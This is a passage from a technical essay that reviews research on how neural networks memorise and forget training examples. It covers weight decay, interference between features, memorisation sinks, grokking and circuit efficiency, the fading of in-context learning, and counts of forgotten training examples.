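| 0.009 | 55% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.012 | 1% | 18% | 53% | 82% |
| 0.015 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.021 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Frequency made a large difference, but only within a narrow range of decay strengths. Without decay the network kept every association, so interference between them in the shared layers was not enough to erase any. That might not hold for one-off examples, since even the rarest association came up about 44 times per run at its original frequency. The table also doesn't show whether the network lost a missing association or never learned it.

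A second experiment changed only the timing of the exposures. All runs with the same random seed used the same 153,600 samples, about 36% of which were additional exposures to the chosen associations. These came first, last or evenly spread through training. Without decay, putting them last instead of first raised the average probability of the correct label by only 0.02. With a decay of 0.012, that probability averaged 0.42 when the additional exposures came first, 0.64 when they were spread out and 0.72 when they came last.

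The law explains the direction of this effect, because each later step of decay shrinks an early exposure's contribution. However, the average for all the other associations was 0.51 when the additional exposures came first and only 0.14 when they came last. In the latter runs, no example reinforced the other associations for roughly the last 217 steps. Gao and colleagues note that the schedules also changed which examples shared a minibatch, so interference and AdamW's rescaling may have contributed. Timing also affects how language models memorise text, where repeats are usually much further apart.

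The law was less accurate quantitatively. It predicts that the frequency an association needs to survive rises in proportion to decay, giving a slope of about 1 on a log-log plot. Across the 53 runs with an identifiable boundary, the slope was 3.05, so doubling the decay raised the required frequency about eightfold.

According to the law, retention should depend only on the ratio of reinforcement to decay. When Gao and colleagues used this ratio to predict the probability of the correct label in held-out runs, the typical error was 0.177. Using decay alone reduced the error to 0.107, and using decay and frequency as separate inputs reduced it to 0.061. Decay and frequency both matter, then, but the law combines them wrongly for this network. Gao and colleagues leave the reason open. AdamW may be part of it, because its rescaling gives rare gradients relatively large steps, whereas the law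 assumes that the total push is proportional to frequency.

### Weight decay is not the only cause of loss

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) splits the effect of an AdamW step on an old example into two terms. The first is interference, which depends on the update that the new example causes. The second comes from weight decay and is the same whatever the new example is. If weight decay were the only cause of forgetting, the network would therefore forget the same amount whatever it trained on next.

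A language model can forget examples more completely when it continues training on new text than when it repeats the same text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training text of a model with 124 million parameters, then continued training. When the later text was always new, the model's advantage on those questions over unseen ones eventually disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times. When they instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Weight decay works the same way in both cases, so the gradient updates must have caused some of the forgetting.

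To measure the effect of decay, Bordt and colleagues wrote the final weights as a sum of all past updates, each shrunk by the decay that came after it. An update made at step t₁ has the following fraction left at step t₂, where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is now the weight-decay setting:

$$\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, half of an update is gone after about 14,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues continued training from the same point at four settings of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget faster, which shows that decay does cause forgetting. But at every setting the model forgot faster than this formula predicts. This could be partly because a memorised answer fails well before its weights have shrunk to zero. The model also forgot when there was no weight decay, which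 is stronger evidence that decay isn't the only cause.

Applying the formula to large models gives perhaps the most direct support for the survival claim. Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of training, decay had removed virtually everything that updates from the first 40% of the run contributed directly to the weights of OLMo-7B. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1, the same is true of the first 10%. Early data can still affect the weights indirectly by steering later training. Since these models still have the basic grammar they presumably learned early, later updates must have rebuilt the weights that carry it, which they would not have done for a fact that appeared only in the early data.

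*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also links weight decay to weaker retention. In its experiments, the gap between a model's loss on unseen text and its loss on training text shrank steadily as weight decay increased. A smaller gap is only indirect evidence of forgetting, since the model may have memorised less in the first place.

Other evidence points to interference. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced changes in loss on memorised text in the Pythia models. They found that models forget repeated passages because other training influences push in conflicting directions, and they say this is why such passages need so many repeats.

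*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies complete disuse in models that were trained on two languages and then on only one. Early on, a model no longer trained on French could relearn it almost at once, so much of the knowledge was still there. By the end, the context of a French passage helped it predict the text little more than it helped a model that had never trained on French. Runs without weight decay showed a trend consistent with the others, so severe loss can follow disuse even without weight decay. But the first drop in performance overstates how much knowledge the model has lost.

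### Inactive features stay intact

Interference needs a route into a circuit. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analysed this route with a model in which every feature has a vector φ, the direction that represents it inside the network. A readout v, which is another vector, combines the active features into a prediction. When training moves to a new task, the average update to the vector of feature i is

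$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta \left( \sum_j \gamma_j\, C_{ij} - \beta_i \right) v$$

Here C measures how often and how strongly features i and j are active together in the new task, γ measures how much the readout relies on feature j, and β measures how well feature i predicts the new answers. If feature i is never active in the new task, C and β are both zero, so the update is zero and the feature doesn't change, however long the network trains on that task.

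This is consistent with the retention law, which also predicts no loss when d is zero. Masip and colleagues note that weight decay would make inactive features fade, but they did not test this. The two accounts differ in how they treat other examples. The law uses a constant rate of loss to represent everything that weakens a pattern, while in the feature model, other examples damage a feature only if they activate it.

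Masip and colleagues trained a small version of the model on five tasks in a row, packing 80 features into 20 dimensions. When no two tasks shared active features, the model forgot almost nothing. When the tasks shared all their features, forgetting, on a scale where 1 is complete loss, was 0.21 if the features meant the same thing in each task, 0.33 if they meant the opposite, and 0.36 if they were active but gave no information about the new answers. Features in this last group keep receiving updates, but none of the updates help preserve them.

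Reinforcement also caused some loss. The 0.21 arose largely because the new task strengthened the shared features, and the old readout was fitted to weaker ones. Training a new readout recovered nearly all the old performance. So reinforcing only one part of a circuit can worsen its output even though the network has lost no information.

Two further results suggest that real networks seldom isolate features completely. Adding layers to the encoder caused some forgetting even when the tasks used separate features. Masip and colleagues argue that this happens because a feature deep in a network depends on weights in every earlier layer, so an update to any of those layers can alter it. They also trained an image classifier on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn, without weight decay. The features that mattered most for each pair stayed active on later images, often because they responded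 to backgrounds such as grass or asphalt. These features weakened during later training, which seemed to cause most of the forgetting. The experiment was small and its method for identifying features is approximate, but it shows that features that remain active can fade without weight decay.

### Giving memorised text its own neurons

If other examples do damage only through active neurons, then neurons that are rarely active should be good places to store memorised text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) built a training method on this idea in *Memorization Sinks*. They wanted to collect memorised text in known neurons so that they could delete it after training.

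In each layer, they kept 70% of the neurons active for every text and made the other 30% a pool of "sinks". Each training text had an identifier that switched on a fixed selection of about 30% of the sinks and switched off the rest, so the same sinks were active whenever that text was repeated. There were far fewer sinks than texts, so texts had to share them, but each sink was inactive for most texts.

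Ghosal and colleagues also proved a result about how a network forgets a memorised text between repeats. For a simplified layer in which only the output weights learn, they showed that m steps on other texts lower the score of the memorised next token by at least

$$\eta\, m\, \varepsilon\, c$$

where ε is the smallest similarity between the neuron activity for the memorised text and for any other, and c is a lower limit on the probability the model gives each token. The proof assumes that no other text continues with the same token. More steps on other texts mean more forgetting, and so does greater similarity.

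A second theorem covers sinks that are active for only a fraction ρ of the other texts. The upper limit on forgetting in these sinks shrinks in proportion to ρ. If a text appears every 40 steps, 39 others can damage its trace in the shared neurons between repeats. If ρ is 0.3, only about 12 of those 39 activate a given sink.

In their main experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with about 344 million parameters on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. An ordinary model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. With the new method, deleting the sinks after training raised the loss on those stories to about 66% of the loss in a model never trained on them, while the loss on unseen stories stayed close to the ordinary model's. Most of the memorised detail was therefore in neurons that each text used only occasionally. The method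 also worked in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, though less completely. Deleting the sinks in those models closed at least half of the gap between training and validation loss.

Two more experiments support the proposed mechanism. When each text activated 70% of the sinks instead of 30%, the method isolated memorised text much less well. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that the sinks were active too often to avoid interference. They also repeated a single story every 40 steps. Its loss rose and fell strongly in an ordinary network, but much less in one with sinks.

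The sinks were rarely active because Ghosal and colleagues switched them off, so the results don't show that networks isolate memorised text by themselves. In their ordinary models, how isolated a memory was depended on the kind of text. One of the two methods they tried could remove memorised strings of random tokens with little harm to the rest of the model, but struggled with memorised stories. They also proved that in a simple linear network, under certain assumptions, gradient descent stores memorised text of the ordinary kind in directions it also uses for general prediction, even when separate ones are available. Memories of ordinary text are therefore probably exposed to interference, while unusual strings may be better protected.

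### When absence itself causes damage

Some weights receive harmful updates because the data don't use them. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found an example in the vocabulary of language models. These models usually have two sets of weights for each token. The input embedding represents the token when it occurs in the text, and the output embedding determines its score as a possible next token.

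If training moves to text in which a certain token never appears, the token's input embedding gets no gradient. Its output embedding still gets one at every position, because the model always gives the token some small probability and the loss pushes that probability down. These gradients are tiny, but they tend to point the same way, and AdamW's rescaling turns them into nearly full-sized steps.

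Han and colleagues trained six language models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at English and code. They then repeated the training with some weights frozen at their original values. In five of the models, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented between 31% and 51% of the forgetting. Most of these weights belonged to tokens that were rare or absent in the Korean text. Training the sixth and smallest model was unstable at its normal learning rate, but at a lower rate, freezing prevented even more of the forgetting. Freezing the corresponding input weights made almost no difference in the four stable models with separate input and output embeddings. Weight decay wasn't responsible, since switching it off changed little in the two models tested.

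The same tokens go unused in the input and output embeddings, but only the output embeddings degrade, because they take part in every prediction. This effect is specific to data with missing vocabulary. When Han and colleagues trained on English instructions instead, output embeddings accounted for little of the forgetting, and freezing weights in the middle of the network helped more.

### Which effect is stronger?

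A memorising circuit's selectivity limits how much training reinforces it, but can also limit how much other examples damage it. In Pope's example, a head that responds only to its own input is nearly inactive on the other 999 examples, so most of the updates from them should barely change it. A combined head is active more often, so examples on which it works poorly or doesn't help have more chances to change it.

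A crude extension of the retention law shows how the two effects trade off. Let a be the share of steps on which other examples activate the circuit, and k the fraction of its strength that such a step removes on average. For small values, retention is then roughly

$$\frac{\eta p}{\eta p + d + a k}$$

Suppose η is 0.1 and k is 0.001. A general circuit has a p of 0.01 and is always active, so a is 1. A memorising circuit has a p of 0.001, but other examples activate it on only 1% of steps.

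| Decay per step | General circuit keeps | Memorising circuit keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 9% |

Without decay, the general circuit falls behind even with ten times as much reinforcement. The two circuits are level at a decay of 0.0001, and the general circuit is well ahead at 0.001. These numbers are only an illustration, and real interference isn't a constant fraction. Updates for other examples can also help a circuit, and this is more likely if the circuit does something widely useful.

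Disuse protects a circuit if other data don't activate it, its weights aren't part of every prediction, and weight decay has little time to act. The input embeddings of tokens absent from the new data nearly meet these conditions, since more than a third of the input-embedding weights in Han and colleagues' Pythia models received no gradient during the Korean training. It harms the circuit when weight decay is strong or prolonged, or when new data keep activating the circuit without reinforcing what it does. Most memorising circuits probably fall between these cases, because they share at least their early layers with everything else the network computes.

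## Do general circuits displace memorising ones because more examples reinforce them?

In grokking, the late jump in accuracy that Pope set out to explain, a general circuit displaces memorised answers. But this may happen because the general circuit needs less weight, not because more examples reinforce it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because adding training examples both increases the weight needed for memorising and reinforces the general circuit more. In-context learning is harder for Pope's explanation to account for, because a circuit that serves every training example can emerge and then be displaced by memorised knowledge.

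### What happens inside a network that groks

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37. There are 12,769 such sums, and Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. It soon got every training sum right, but it failed on most of the others until about epoch 10,000.

The rule the network eventually learned treats each number as a position on a circle, like a mark on a clock. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles to find the position of the answer. It does this at five frequencies, so each number has five different angles, and only the right answer scores highly at all five frequencies. This circuit works for every sum, whereas a memorised answer works for only one, or for two if the network treats a + b and b + a alike.

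In their deletion test, Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output and called the resulting training loss the excluded loss. To compute the restricted loss, they instead kept only those frequencies.

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays flat |
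| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The falling excluded loss in the first period shows that the network was memorising without the general circuit. The circuit started to grow around epoch 1,400, about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. Test performance improved so late because the network still had its memorised answers, which pushed the output towards wrong answers on unseen sums.

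The sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit grew, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay drives the change. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data in needlessly complicated ways.

### The debate under the 2022 post

Pope expected memorising circuits to merge step by step until a single general one covered every sum.

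Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had offered a different explanation of grokking, replied in the comments on Pope's post. Shah thought memorising is complicated for a network and takes many weights, so the memorised answers might reach a probability of only about 95%. The true rule is simpler and can reach 99%, so once training finds it, gradient descent strengthens it. Shah also suggested that memorised answers stay imperfect partly because only one example reinforces each of them, so reinforcement plays a role in this explanation too.

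They disagreed more about how networks move from memorising circuits to general ones. Shah suspected that modular arithmetic has only two solutions, memorising and the true rule, with no intermediate solutions for circuits to merge into. Shah thought gradual merging probably does happen in most other networks, which would explain why their loss usually falls smoothly. Shah therefore accepted much of Pope's picture for ordinary networks but not for grokking, which Pope had used to support it.

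The excluded loss shows that the general circuit grew over thousands of epochs, so the network didn't find a finished solution by chance. The measurements also don't perfectly fit the idea that many small circuits merged, because they show one circuit growing stronger.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* suggests that training doesn't usually make such a switch, because refining a solution that already works reasonably well is an easier way to reduce the loss than replacing it, even with a simpler one. If so, grokking may be a poor guide to what happens in most networks.

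Pope also noted that in one replication of grokking, test loss began to fall around step 13,000, but the lowest values of the training loss did not start to improve until about step 23,000. Pope concluded that, at least at first, the network did not generalise because doing so reduced its training loss. Shah agreed that this was important and that the simpler-rule explanation didn't predict it. The delay is also a problem for Pope's explanation, because reinforcement comes from the gradient of the training loss, so a change driven by reinforcement should normally lower that loss. Weight decay can explain the delay more easily, because it keeps changing the weights even when the training loss is flat.

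### Why the learning-rate experiments settled little

Shah suggested multiplying the learning rate by 100 after memorisation to test whether the network has already found the general circuit. Gradients are tiny by then, so if the network only needs to strengthen that circuit, the switch should happen about 100 times faster. If it still has to merge circuits one after another, the speed-up should be smaller.

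Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried this on modular addition. A 100-fold increase ruined the network's accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened grokking from 1,700 steps to about 150. Shah at first called this relatively strong evidence for the simpler-rule story.

Pope then ran a similar experiment, raising the learning rate after 1,000 steps. With a 50-fold increase the network generalised sooner, but with a tenfold increase it never fully generalised. In both runs, training accuracy first fell to the level of test accuracy. The higher learning rate had apparently destroyed what the network had memorised, so the network was relearning the task rather than completing a switch from memorising to general circuits that was already under way.

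Lieberum's first result had a possible flaw too. If 3 + 5 is in the training set and 5 + 3 is in the test set, a network can get the second sum right just by learning that order doesn't matter. Test accuracy was already near 50% when training accuracy reached 100%, which is about what this shortcut would give.

Lieberum tried two more tasks. In one, the network had to combine permutations, where order does matter, and raising the learning rate never helped. In the other, modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well when used from the start of training, but switching to it after grokking had begun destroyed the network's progress. Shah eventually agreed that raising the learning rate tenfold doesn't reliably speed up grokking.

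These were a few quick runs with different settings, and even a clean result would not have settled the question, because a higher learning rate scales up the updates to both kinds of circuit. It doesn't change how many examples each circuit serves or how much weight each one needs.

### The efficiency explanation

Shah later co-authored *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, which makes the idea of a simpler rule measurable. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

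Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by scaling up the logits, which makes its answers more confident. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The more efficient circuit produces larger logits with the same amount of weight, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the less efficient one. Grokking then requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

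The researchers tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. The general table gave the right answers on both training and test examples. The memorising table was right on training examples but gave wrong answers with high confidence on test examples. Gradient descent could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the two tables contributed equally, the general table had a norm of 1 and the memorising table had a norm of 2. The researchers also made the general table slower to learn.

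The memorising table dominated at first. The general table didn't grow much until about step 2,500, and then it took over. When the researchers raised its norm to 4, it never grew. When both tables learned equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss, so there was no grokking.

Both tables gave the same answers on every training example, so they were equally general in Pope's sense. A difference in efficiency was enough to decide which one won. However, the simulation treats memorisation as a single circuit whose strength rises and falls as a whole, whereas in Pope's account each memorised answer has its own circuit, which is rarely reinforced.

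### Why a larger dataset helps both explanations

Suppose memorising one example takes an amount c of squared weight, and a general circuit takes an amount C however many examples it serves. For D examples, memorising takes cD in total. The two solutions need the same weight at the critical dataset size:

$$D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{C}{c}$$

If c is 1 and C is 1,000, memorising 500 examples takes half as much weight as the general circuit, and memorising 4,000 takes four times as much. Weight decay should therefore favour memorising below 1,000 examples and the general circuit above that. The strength of the decay doesn't appear in the formula because it scales the penalty on both circuits equally.

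This calculation is much cruder than the theory in the paper, but it shows why the explanations are hard to separate. The general circuit is more efficient on large datasets because it handles more examples with the same weights. Efficiency therefore still depends on how many examples a circuit handles, relative to the weights it needs.

To check how dataset size affects the weights each kind of circuit needs, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn, and others on so much data that the general circuit produced nearly all of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while the general ones did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than some of the general ones.

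### Taking examples away

The theory predicted that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. The researchers called this ungrokking. It differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting because the continued training adds no new examples, and the general circuit already gets all the remaining ones right.

They trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then on subsets of different sizes. On large subsets, test accuracy stayed near 100%. Below a fairly sharp threshold in subset size, it fell almost to zero, while training accuracy remained perfect. The threshold was the same across a range of weight-decay strengths, as the theory predicts. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks and saw ungrokking in many of them, usually with a threshold that didn't depend on weight decay.

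Reinforcement can explain part of this. Each sum makes up a larger share of the training data in a subset of 500 than it did among 12,769, so training reinforces each memorised answer more. But the general circuit still works for all 500 sums, while a memorised answer works for one or two. If the number of examples a circuit works for determined whether the network kept it, the general circuit should have survived, especially since it was fully formed at the start.

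The fixed threshold is also hard to explain if memorising circuits lose because they are reinforced too rarely to withstand decay, as in the retention law. Stronger decay should then hurt them most and let the general circuit survive on smaller subsets, but the threshold stayed the same when decay increased.

Near the threshold dataset size, the memorising and general circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might keep a mixture of both. To test this, the researchers trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy, and one reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run, accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect training had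 produced a more efficient version of the general circuit.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking. The theory allows it but doesn't require it, because the network could also have settled on one circuit. A gradual takeover driven by reinforcement could also produce middling accuracy.

The runs also show that the critical size depends on a network's history. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached a test accuracy of about 70%. Networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums. The researchers conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns. So the number of examples needed to form a general circuit can't tell us how many are needed to keep it.

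### Where the two explanations differ

| Finding | Frequency of reinforcement | Circuit efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The general circuit wins on large datasets | Predicts this | Predicts this |
| Grokking is faster with stronger weight decay | Predicts this | Predicts this |
| Networks grok when every update uses all the examples | Doesn't explain this | Fits |
| A general circuit gives way on a small subset of its examples | Doesn't predict this | Predicted this in advance |
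| The threshold doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay | Doesn't predict this | Predicted this in advance |
| Some networks grok without weight decay | Fits if other updates damage memorised answers | Doesn't explain this |

For grokking with weight decay, efficiency is clearly the better explanation. Its largest gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it doesn't account for grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself slightly favour efficient solutions, adding to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking becomes slower as decay gets weaker but doesn't always disappear. They also can't explain why general circuits are slower to learn, or why grokking takes so much longer as the dataset shrinks.

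Pope's explanation would be better if it were based on the total push on a circuit, relative to how much weight the circuit needs, instead of the number of updates. But then it would be very close to the efficiency theory.

### A circuit that serves every example and still loses

In grokking, the circuit that serves the most examples displaces the others, at least on large datasets. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which that circuit was displaced instead.

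In one experiment, transformers trained on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images, then a query image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, so the network could find a match and copy its label, which is called in-context learning. This method works for every training sequence. But each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels, which is called in-weights learning.

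Two tests separated these strategies. In the first, the researchers randomly gave two familiar characters the labels 0 and 1, so only copying labels from the context could beat chance. In the second, no image in the context matched the query, so only memorised labels could help.

In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly disappeared. Over the same period, accuracy on the second test rose very slowly and training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings missed the decline because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

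This is almost the reverse of grokking. The copying circuit helps with every sequence, while the memorised label of one character helps with only about one in 1,600, so by Pope's count the copying circuit gets far more reinforcement. Pope also expects the opposite order, with memorising circuits coming first and general ones replacing them.

### Weight decay and room in the network

The networks that lost in-context learning had no weight decay. When Singh and colleagues added L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights that works much like weight decay, in-context learning declined more slowly, and at suitable strengths it did not decline for as long as they trained. In-weights learning then faded instead. If the penalty was too strong, in-context learning still faded, and in-weights learning never developed.

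Copying from the context therefore seems to need less weight than memorising 1,600 labels, as the efficiency theory suggests. Without a penalty on weights, that advantage matters little. As in grokking, the benefit of weight decay fits both explanations.

In-context learning still faded when the penalty covered only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the sequence. It lasted longer when the penalty covered either the image encoder or the feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that networks store much of their memorised knowledge. Penalising memorisation more heavily thus protected the copying circuit, even though the data reinforced copying just as often as before.

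Singh and colleagues also varied the embedding size, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each item in a sequence. In wider networks, in-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. To test whether width made networks better at copying, they trained some networks on data that only copying could solve and others on data that only memorising could solve. Extra width consistently helped only with memorising. In-context learning therefore probably declined more slowly because a wider network has more room for both solutions, so they compete less. Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect.

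In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found that width can have the opposite effect on a different task. Their networks learned to predict sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. In networks four times as wide, the in-context solution appeared only when the training data came from 16 times as many chains. Park and colleagues suspect that the additional weights made the chains easier to memorise.

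### Why the copying circuit loses

The Markov chains also suggest a reason for the fading. A network can estimate a chain's probabilities by counting transitions in the sequence so far, which works for any chain. Or it can memorise the training chains and use the sequence to identify which one produced it. Counting gives a noisy estimate, especially early in a sequence, while a memorised chain gives accurate probabilities once the network has identified it.

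With 64 training chains, the networks learned to count and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly shifted to recognising memorised chains. Park and colleagues modelled each network's predictions as a weighted mixture of four simple algorithms, and the mixture fitted almost perfectly. From the weights estimated on the training chains, they could also predict how the network's performance on new chains would rise and fall. They conclude that memorising takes over because it reaches a lower loss on the training data.

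The same may be true of the handwritten characters. In the 2023 paper, Singh and colleagues suggested that copying might never be quite as accurate as memorising, because attention spreads over several items and can't pick out a match perfectly. If copying gives the right label a probability of 99%, the remaining gradient is small. But over 50 million steps, each of the 1,600 characters is the query at least 31,000 times, and these small gradients can gradually build up a memorised label. They do little to improve the copying circuit if it is already as accurate as it can get.

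Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the earlier one, tested this idea directly in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They used a smaller, two-layer transformer and showed it only two labelled images before each query. One of the images always showed the same character as the query, but usually in a different person's handwriting. When the researchers made that image identical to the query, in-context learning no longer faded. It also showed no sign of fading in the larger networks from the 2023 experiments.

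The copying circuit applied to every sequence in both cases. The change affected only how well the circuit worked, and that was enough to reverse the outcome.

### The winner keeps half of the loser

The 2025 experiments also showed that the network learns a hybrid strategy instead of switching to pure memorisation. It uses its memory of which label belongs to the query to pick that label from those in the context. If the correct label isn't there, the network does little better than chance.

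Both strategies use the same second layer, which finds the right label in the context and copies it to the output. They differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, this layer attaches each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can find the label next to a matching image. For the hybrid strategy, the first layer processes each label without regard to the image beside it.

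To confirm this, the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training. The swap barely changed the behaviour of versions from after the second layer had first formed. The change from one strategy to the other had therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

Sharing the second layer also helped in-context learning to emerge. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. But in-context learning did not appear when the researchers took a network that had fully learned the hybrid strategy and trained it on data that either strategy could solve.

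They summarised this mixture of help and competition in a small mathematical model:

$$L = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\, L_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\, \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

Each of the first two losses measures how far one strategy is from being fully learned. The vectors a and d represent the first-layer parts of the in-context and hybrid strategies, and two other vectors represent the second layer, which both strategies share. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time. μ is the error that remains even when in-context learning is perfect.

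In the simulation, d has 160 components and a has 20, so in-context learning develops first. If μ is above zero, only the hybrid strategy can bring the total loss to zero, and it slowly takes over and drives a back to zero. If μ is zero, which corresponds to making the images identical, either strategy can eliminate the loss, and the faster one stays. The model reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning without including how many examples each strategy serves or how often each is updated.

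This also complicates Pope's count. The copying part of the hybrid strategy still applies to every sequence, while each memorised association applies to one character. A circuit can therefore be displaced even while training reinforces one of its parts as often as before.

### Does this refute the hypothesis?

The fading of in-context learning refutes the claim that whichever circuit helps with the most training examples eventually displaces the others. A circuit can help with all of them and still be displaced by one that fits them slightly better. Helping with more examples may still give a circuit an advantage over another that fits equally well and needs the same amount of weight. The fading doesn't rule this out, because copying and memorising differ both in how well they fit and in how much weight they need.

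There is also some evidence that frequency affects how quickly memorisation takes over. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 20 images of each of 12,800 characters and the other with 160 images of each of 1,600. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly with 12,800 characters, perhaps because each character appeared only an eighth as often. But the network also had eight times as many labels to memorise, so this comparison, like those of dataset size in grokking, doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

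Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, compared common and rare words within the same retrained versions of BERT, a language model. They measured how much more accurately they could tell nouns from adjectives using the model's seventh layer, which has access to the rest of the sentence, than using the word's embedding alone. This benefit from context shrank during training, and it shrank faster for common words than for rare ones. Anand and colleagues suggest that this is because the embeddings of common words receive far more gradient updates.

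This agrees with Pope that frequent reinforcement strengthens a circuit, but here it strengthens what the model has memorised about individual words and weakens a more general way of using context. Common and rare words can also differ in other ways, such as how predictable their contexts are.

An experiment by Anand and colleagues on small transformers gives further support. They reset all the word embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, which erased whatever the network had memorised in them. The network kept its ability to work out a completely unfamiliar word's role from context, which otherwise disappeared early in training. L2 regularisation did not preserve this ability. When they stopped the resets partway through training, the network could memorise common words and still rely on context for rare ones.

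The resets show that accumulated updates to the embeddings help to displace the more general solution, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of updates. Each reset also removes the weight built up in the embeddings and makes every word unfamiliar again, which forces the network to practise using context. Comparing a network trained on 100 supporting examples with one trained on 10 heavily weighted ones wouldn't fully isolate the effect either, because each additional example is also one more thing to memorise.

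## What do statistics on forgotten training examples show?

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgot each training image and found large differences between images that recur from one training run to the next. Image classifiers usually see every training image once per epoch, so these differences can't come from how often the network saw each image. They fit Pope's idea that other examples reinforce a circuit and so preserve it, but they have several other possible causes.

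### Counting forgetting events

A forgetting event occurs when a network classifies an image correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. Checking every image after every step would take too much computation, so Toneva and colleagues checked an image only when it came up in a minibatch, just before the network updated on it. Three images might give these results over eight epochs, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

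| Image | Epochs 1 to 8 | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | never learned |

Image A is unforgettable, meaning the network never gets it wrong after first getting it right. The network forgets image B in epochs 4 and 6. It never learns image C and so can't forget it, but Toneva and colleagues rank such images as the most forgotten.

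The timing of the checks is well suited to testing Pope's hypothesis. With 50,000 images and minibatches of 100, an average of 500 steps pass between consecutive checks of the same image, and only one of those steps includes that image. Each check therefore shows whether what the network had learned about the image survived hundreds of updates on other images. The count is a lower bound, because it misses cases where the network forgets an image and relearns it between checks.

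### Which images do networks forget?

The share of unforgettable images varied greatly between datasets. For the first three datasets in the table, the share counts only images that were unforgettable in all five training runs. The last column shows how much of the data Toneva and colleagues could remove, starting with the least forgotten images, and still train a new network to about the same accuracy.

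| Dataset | Unforgettable | Removable |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.6% | 8% |

Permuted MNIST rearranges the pixels of every digit in the same random way, so neighbouring pixels no longer form strokes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs, ten times as many as CIFAR-10, with a tenth as many images in each.

On CIFAR-10, the forgetting counts from two runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.89, and the totals from two sets of five runs had a correlation of 0.98. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, Toneva and colleagues trained a second network with shuffled gradients, which kept the sizes of the updates but made their directions meaningless. That network forgot each image at most twice.

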